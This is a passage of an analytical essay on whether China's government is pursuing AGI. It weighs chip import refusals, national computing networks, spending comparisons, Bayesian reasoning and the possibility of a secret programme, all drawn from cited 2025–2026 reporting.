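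In the leaked transcript, Liang tells investors that "the government won't give me a single cent". *The DeepSeek Thesis* takes him to mean that the state would not rescue a failed DeepSeek, and warns against reading the remark literally. In The Low Down's translation, he is explaining why his company must earn money, unlike Bell Labs, the research laboratory of an American telephone company. Either way, he was reassuring prospective investors, so he had a reason to sound independent. The remark does fit the funding record up to that point, since the state had contributed almost nothing while DeepSeek was becoming famous.

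Official priorities are easier to see in DeepSeek's choice of chips. The company has helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to powerful models, and Liang reportedly told investors that he buys Huawei chips mainly to support a domestic industry. He has thus accepted some inconvenience for technological self-sufficiency, a goal the leadership has stated plainly and funded.

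MiniMax is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and controlled through shares with extra votes. Its investors include Alibaba, Tencent and private funds. Chinese regulators can still delay its products or restrict its business in China, and they have used such powers against technology companies before. There is much more public evidence that the state can restrain a company like MiniMax than that it has asked one to build AGI.

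## Spending, chips and regulation as signs of intent

By late 2026 the Chinese state was investing in AI companies, planning data centres on a huge scale and rationing foreign chips. These actions take money or time, so they are better evidence of what the government wants than slogans are. But someone who expects to find an AGI programme can see one in almost any large sum, so it helps to decide in advance what such a programme would involve.

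A government trying to reach AGI within a few years would probably do four things. It would gather computing power in a few places, because training the most capable models takes many chips working together. It would put one body in charge, with authority over companies and ministries. It would buy good chips from anyone who would sell them, since waiting for Chinese factories to catch up could take years. And if it believed that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting power, it would keep its best results secret.

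When Xi Jinping visited a technology park outside Beijing in February 2026, he told entrepreneurs, researchers and officials to make full use of China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, according to the Greek news site Enikos, relaying a New York Times report.

That same month, Chan proposed three indicators of whether Beijing was applying this approach to AGI. If it were, he argued, it would have moved faster to import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible, and it would be taking over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and steering companies away from open models. He saw no sign of any of these, but said a sudden change would be worth noticing. He did not include the appointment of a lead body among his indicators, and neither the Party leadership nor the State Council has publicly appointed one.

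### Chips waiting in Hong Kong

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, but in some respects Chinese chips still can't match it. The United States barred its export to China until December 2025, when President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy it. By the end of May 2026, his administration had approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to House committee licensing data described in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*.

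Beijing then kept most of the H200s out. In July, The Information reported that officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running trained models). In early November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

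Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended in October, but told analysts on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The company gave no reason. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said China had largely refused delivery even before then. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the chips were still for sale and that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own, according to World Journal's *貝森特：Nvidia晶片Ｈ200賣中國的政策不變*. Bessent was defending American policy, but his account broadly agrees with Feldgoise's.

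Chan's first indicator therefore points the same way as in February, but more strongly, because officials might still have been undecided then. By November, hundreds of thousands of useful chips were at the border, and officials had left most of them there.

Officials did make an exception for training, though, so they were not indifferent to frontier research. Even 200,000 H200s would be enough for two clusters of 100,000, the size American companies were already building in early 2025. A state-led AGI programme would presumably have given them all to one or two laboratories, but officials seem to have divided them among competing companies in lots too small for a cluster of that size.

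### A national computing network

Chan's second indicator, the national computing network, has changed more. He described it as a long-term attempt to make better use of data centres scattered across the country. In April 2026 a "top-level decision" placed it among six national infrastructure networks, alongside water supply, power grids and underground pipes, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The article says that a national platform meant to "centrally pool the nation's computing resources" is connecting local platforms in 31 provincial-level regions. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the industry ministry now monitors computing power nationwide.

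China's national computing platform is a marketplace with more than 10,000 business users and 200 service providers, rather than the kind of pooling an AGI programme would need. *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026) describes a decades-long project to make computing power as easy to use as a light switch. Connecting distant data centres suits many customers with small jobs. Training one very large model usually requires chips that sit close together and exchange data constantly, so a national market for computing is a poor substitute for a big cluster.

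The government may be preparing a more centralised plan. Bloomberg reported in June that government agencies were drafting a programme to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres and link them into one network by 2028 (Avcioglu, 2026, *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*). The government has not confirmed the plan, and the details may change.

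If the plan goes ahead, the state will control much more computing power than it does now. But the uses Bloomberg's sources mentioned were healthcare, transport and city management. Domestic suppliers would also provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including the chips, and planners in a hurry to build AGI would be unlikely to limit themselves to weaker domestic chips. Bloomberg did not suggest that the state would take over private companies' data centres.

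China Mobile's new sites are still worth watching. China Daily describes some as "gigawatt-level", which is large enough for a very big training cluster. If the government reserved one for a single laboratory, it would be doing what Chan said to look for, whatever it called the project.

### Open models as an indicator

Chan's third indicator shows no sign of change yet. The government added support for open-source models to its work report in 2026, and the leading companies still release such models.

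The openness of Chinese models is the weakest of the three indicators. As long as Chinese companies mostly trail the American leaders, even a government that wanted AGI would gain little by closing Chinese models. This indicator might therefore not change until a race to AGI was nearly over, whereas a shift in chip imports or the control of data centres should show up years earlier.

### What the money pays for

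The largest sums that analysts cite have different purposes, and most cover several years. The table converts them to yearly averages where it can.

| Money | Total | Average per year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of China programme | 1 trillion yuan over five years | $28 billion | The whole AI sector |
| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan over three years | $17.5 billion | Cloud and AI hardware |
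| State-guided investment funds | Over $184 billion, 2000–2023 | About $8 billion | Investment in AI companies |
| National chip fund, third round | $47 billion | – | Semiconductor industry |
| Computing networks, all investors | 4 trillion yuan, 2026–2030 | $118 billion | Data centres and the links between them |

The Bank of China announced its programme in January 2025 at an event that every major economic ministry attended. Its chairman, Ge Haijiao, called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security". In ChinaTalk's debate, the Believer takes this as proof of commitment. The Skeptic replies that the money also covers robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other low-flying aircraft, and that state banks prefer safe, mature technologies to speculative research. The Believer's one good answer is that Ge named computing centres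 in the eight national hubs as a priority, but nobody at the launch seems to have presented AGI as the programme's purpose.

In early 2025, Alibaba planned to spend more than it had on all capital projects in the previous ten years. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that September that the company would spend still more, but he gave no new total. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million Nvidia graphics cards of a less powerful type that American rules allow. The list price was more than $35 billion, about twice Alibaba's total planned spending for an average year. Demand at these companies has clearly grown, though these cards are better suited to serving customers than to training the largest models.

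The estimate for state-guided funds comes from economists cited by the New York Times, as relayed by Enikos. It covers a period ending in 2023, only a year after ChatGPT appeared. Until then, Chinese AI was best known for surveillance and face recognition, and the same report says Chinese researchers had focused less than Americans on large language models. Very little of that money can therefore have been invested with AGI in mind.

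The state may spend much more on chips than the $47 billion fund. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, cites a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan in further subsidies. She considers self-reliance Beijing's top goal for AI computing. The chip spending and the decision to leave the H200s in Hong Kong both fit that goal.

### Comparing American and Chinese spending

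Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. The International Energy Agency had similar figures, finding that five technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025 and expecting a rise of another 75 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The four companies' plans are about 26 times the Bank of China's $28 billion a year.

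That ratio is almost meaningless because the two figures measure different things. The American companies are buying buildings, chips and equipment, while the Bank of China is offering finance, including loans, bonds, insurance, leasing and equity. A data centre built with one of its loans might also appear in the owner's capital spending, so adding the two would count it twice. The bank is also only one lender, and its figure excludes what Alibaba and Tencent spend from their own profits.

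The last row of the table offers a fairer comparison. In July 2026 a spokesperson for the national planning agency said that China's computing networks would attract 4 trillion yuan of new investment by 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan in new direct* (2026). That averages about $118 billion a year, which makes the American figure only about six times as large. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров, чтобы вытеснить Nvidia и обогнать* points out that labour, components and construction cost less in China, so the gap may be smaller still in real terms. But the Chinese figure is a forecast, and officials have an interest in making it sound large.

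American companies outspend China by any of these measures, but their $725 billion includes spending on ordinary cloud services and, at Amazon, warehouses, as well as on AI. China's smaller total therefore does not show that it has stayed out of an AGI race.

### Why low spending is weak evidence

Even a perfect comparison of spending would not settle whether China's government wants AGI, because a government that badly wanted it might spend little if it could not buy the chips it needed. Chips are one of the largest costs of an AI data centre, and American export controls have limited China's supply since 2022.

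A short calculation shows how much this matters. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing is driving for AGI in the next few years, and then learns that China spends much less than the United States. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of low spending if there is a drive ÷ chance of low spending if there is not)

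If chips were plentiful, low spending would be strong evidence against an AGI drive. Suppose a government without such a drive has a 90 percent chance of spending less than the American companies, and a government with one has a 20 percent chance. If the probability of a drive was 30 percent before considering spending, the odds were 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 0.2/0.9 gives odds of about 0.095, so low spending would reduce the probability to about 9 percent.

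Now suppose chips are so scarce that even a government with an AGI drive would have an 80 percent chance of spending little. The odds become 0.43 × 0.8/0.9, or 0.38, so learning about the low spending reduces the probability only from 30 percent to 28 percent.

Advanced chips were clearly scarce in China in late 2026. CNA's source said that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. US export controls have therefore made China's low spending nearly useless as evidence of its intent, though some American officials and analysts cite it as reassurance.

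### Scattered chips and refused chips

Better evidence against an AGI drive would be behavior that a shortage of chips cannot explain. The scattered and underused chips of early 2025 are one example, since a government that wanted AGI but had too few chips should guard and pool them.

Scattered and idle chips count against a Chinese drive toward AGI, but less than they did. Local performance targets explain some of the scattering, and older chips of different makes can be hard to combine for one large training run. The evidence is also almost two years old. According to Xinhua, China's computing capacity for AI had reached 2,185 exaflops by June 2026, up 177 percent in a year (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). Large numbers of good chips are unlikely to be idle when buyers will pay three times last year's price.

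The H200s in Hong Kong are better evidence, because Beijing itself chose to refuse them despite a chip shortage. The American government had licensed the sales, and Chinese companies wanted the chips. In the invented example, a government with no AGI drive might have a 60 percent chance of limiting the imports, to help Chinese chipmakers, while a government with one might have only a 20 percent chance. The odds that Beijing has such a drive would then fall from 0.38 to about 0.13, which is a probability of about 11 percent.

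How far the probability falls depends mainly on that 20 percent, which is debatable. Beijing may have feared that the United States would cut off the supply once Chinese laboratories relied on it. In November 2026 Washington gave it new reasons for that fear. A rule aimed at overseas data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies now requires export licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A week later the United States blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*. The rule is a problem for any laboratory that had planned to rent chips in those countries. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that, before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast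 that China would rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power abroad by the end of 2027.

A government that wanted AGI by 2040, say, might well refuse foreign chips in 2026 so that Chinese factories would have customers and improve. If the chance that a government driving toward AGI would refuse the chips is raised from 20 percent to 40 to allow for this, the probability of a drive becomes 20 percent instead of 11. The refusal is good evidence that Beijing is not rushing to build AGI, but it is little help in judging whether Beijing wants AGI eventually.

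### Licences and human-like chatbots

Chinese regulators have also been willing to slow AI companies down. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration kept Baidu's chatbot from the public for months while the agency finished its rules, even though the whole industry was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. Licensing still took several months for some companies in early 2025, according to ChinaTalk.

China's rules for AI services that imitate human interaction, such as virtual companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. In a December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration had proposed requiring providers to warn users against excessive use and step in when they showed signs of addiction. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents as the deadline approached. These products had users, and some brought in money that companies could have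 spent on research.

The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate sees the licensing delays as a sign that the state will give up speed for control and social stability. That is surely right about products for the public. But the delays do not help much in deciding whether the state is pursuing diffusion or AGI, because they also slowed the spread of AI, which the government openly wants. If it also wanted AGI without saying so, it might delay that for the sake of control too.

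The rules also reveal little about AGI because they apply when a model is offered to the public, not when it is trained. The 2023 measures cover services for the public in China and exempt research that a company keeps to itself. A laboratory could train a far more capable model without applying for this licence, as long as it did not offer the model to the public. Limits on the size of models, or tests a model must pass before training continues, would be much better evidence of how officials regard AGI, though they might reflect either ambition or fear.

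The Believer answers that Chinese thought leaders have expressed concern about existential risks from AGI, which they would have no reason to do unless they believed in very powerful AI. That is a fair point about those thinkers, but it does not show what regulators believe. Officials could have written the companion rules for today's products without thinking about AGI.

### Could there be a secret programme?

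All the evidence so far is public, and China could be hiding an AGI programme, as it has hidden a strategic weapons programme before. Chan thinks this unlikely, partly because a government hiding such a programme would probably try to stop company founders from talking about AGI so often. That argument is weak because founders were using the term long before anyone had a reason to hide it, and sudden silence would attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to tell him.

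By Flyorov's reasoning, if the state had recruited China's best AI researchers for a secret AGI programme, many of them would probably have stopped publishing, releasing models and speaking at conferences. The best-known ones have not. They appeared together at Tsinghua in January 2026, and several run companies that have since published new models or raised money from investors. A secret programme could use less famous people, or scientists who already work for the military, but it would then lack most of the country's strongest teams.

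Computing power would be easier to hide. A cluster of 100,000 H200s can perform roughly 100 exaflops by the usual measure for AI work. If Chinese officials count in the same way, that is less than 5 percent of the capacity they reported for June 2026, so it would not stand out in national totals. Satellites can photograph a large data centre and its power supply, but they cannot show whose program is running inside. As state telecom companies build bigger sites, hiding a cluster among them will become easier.

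Smuggling could supply some of the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. The Institute for Progress had expected smuggling to provide about 7 percent of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. But private companies have plenty of reason to buy smuggled chips. A state programme would also have had an easier source, since officials could have let in more H200s under the names of approved companies.

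The lack of public evidence for a secret AGI programme is a stronger argument against a large programme than a small one. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. An AGI effort on anything like that scale would need so many chips, engineers and power stations that foreign governments, and probably journalists, would very likely have noticed. The absence of such signs from the public record is therefore strong evidence against one. A few hundred researchers with 10,000 chips could work for years without outsiders noticing, so the public record can't rule out a project of that size. But they would have no more H200s than each of several Chinese internet companies received in 2026, and would need an unusually good idea to reach AGI first.
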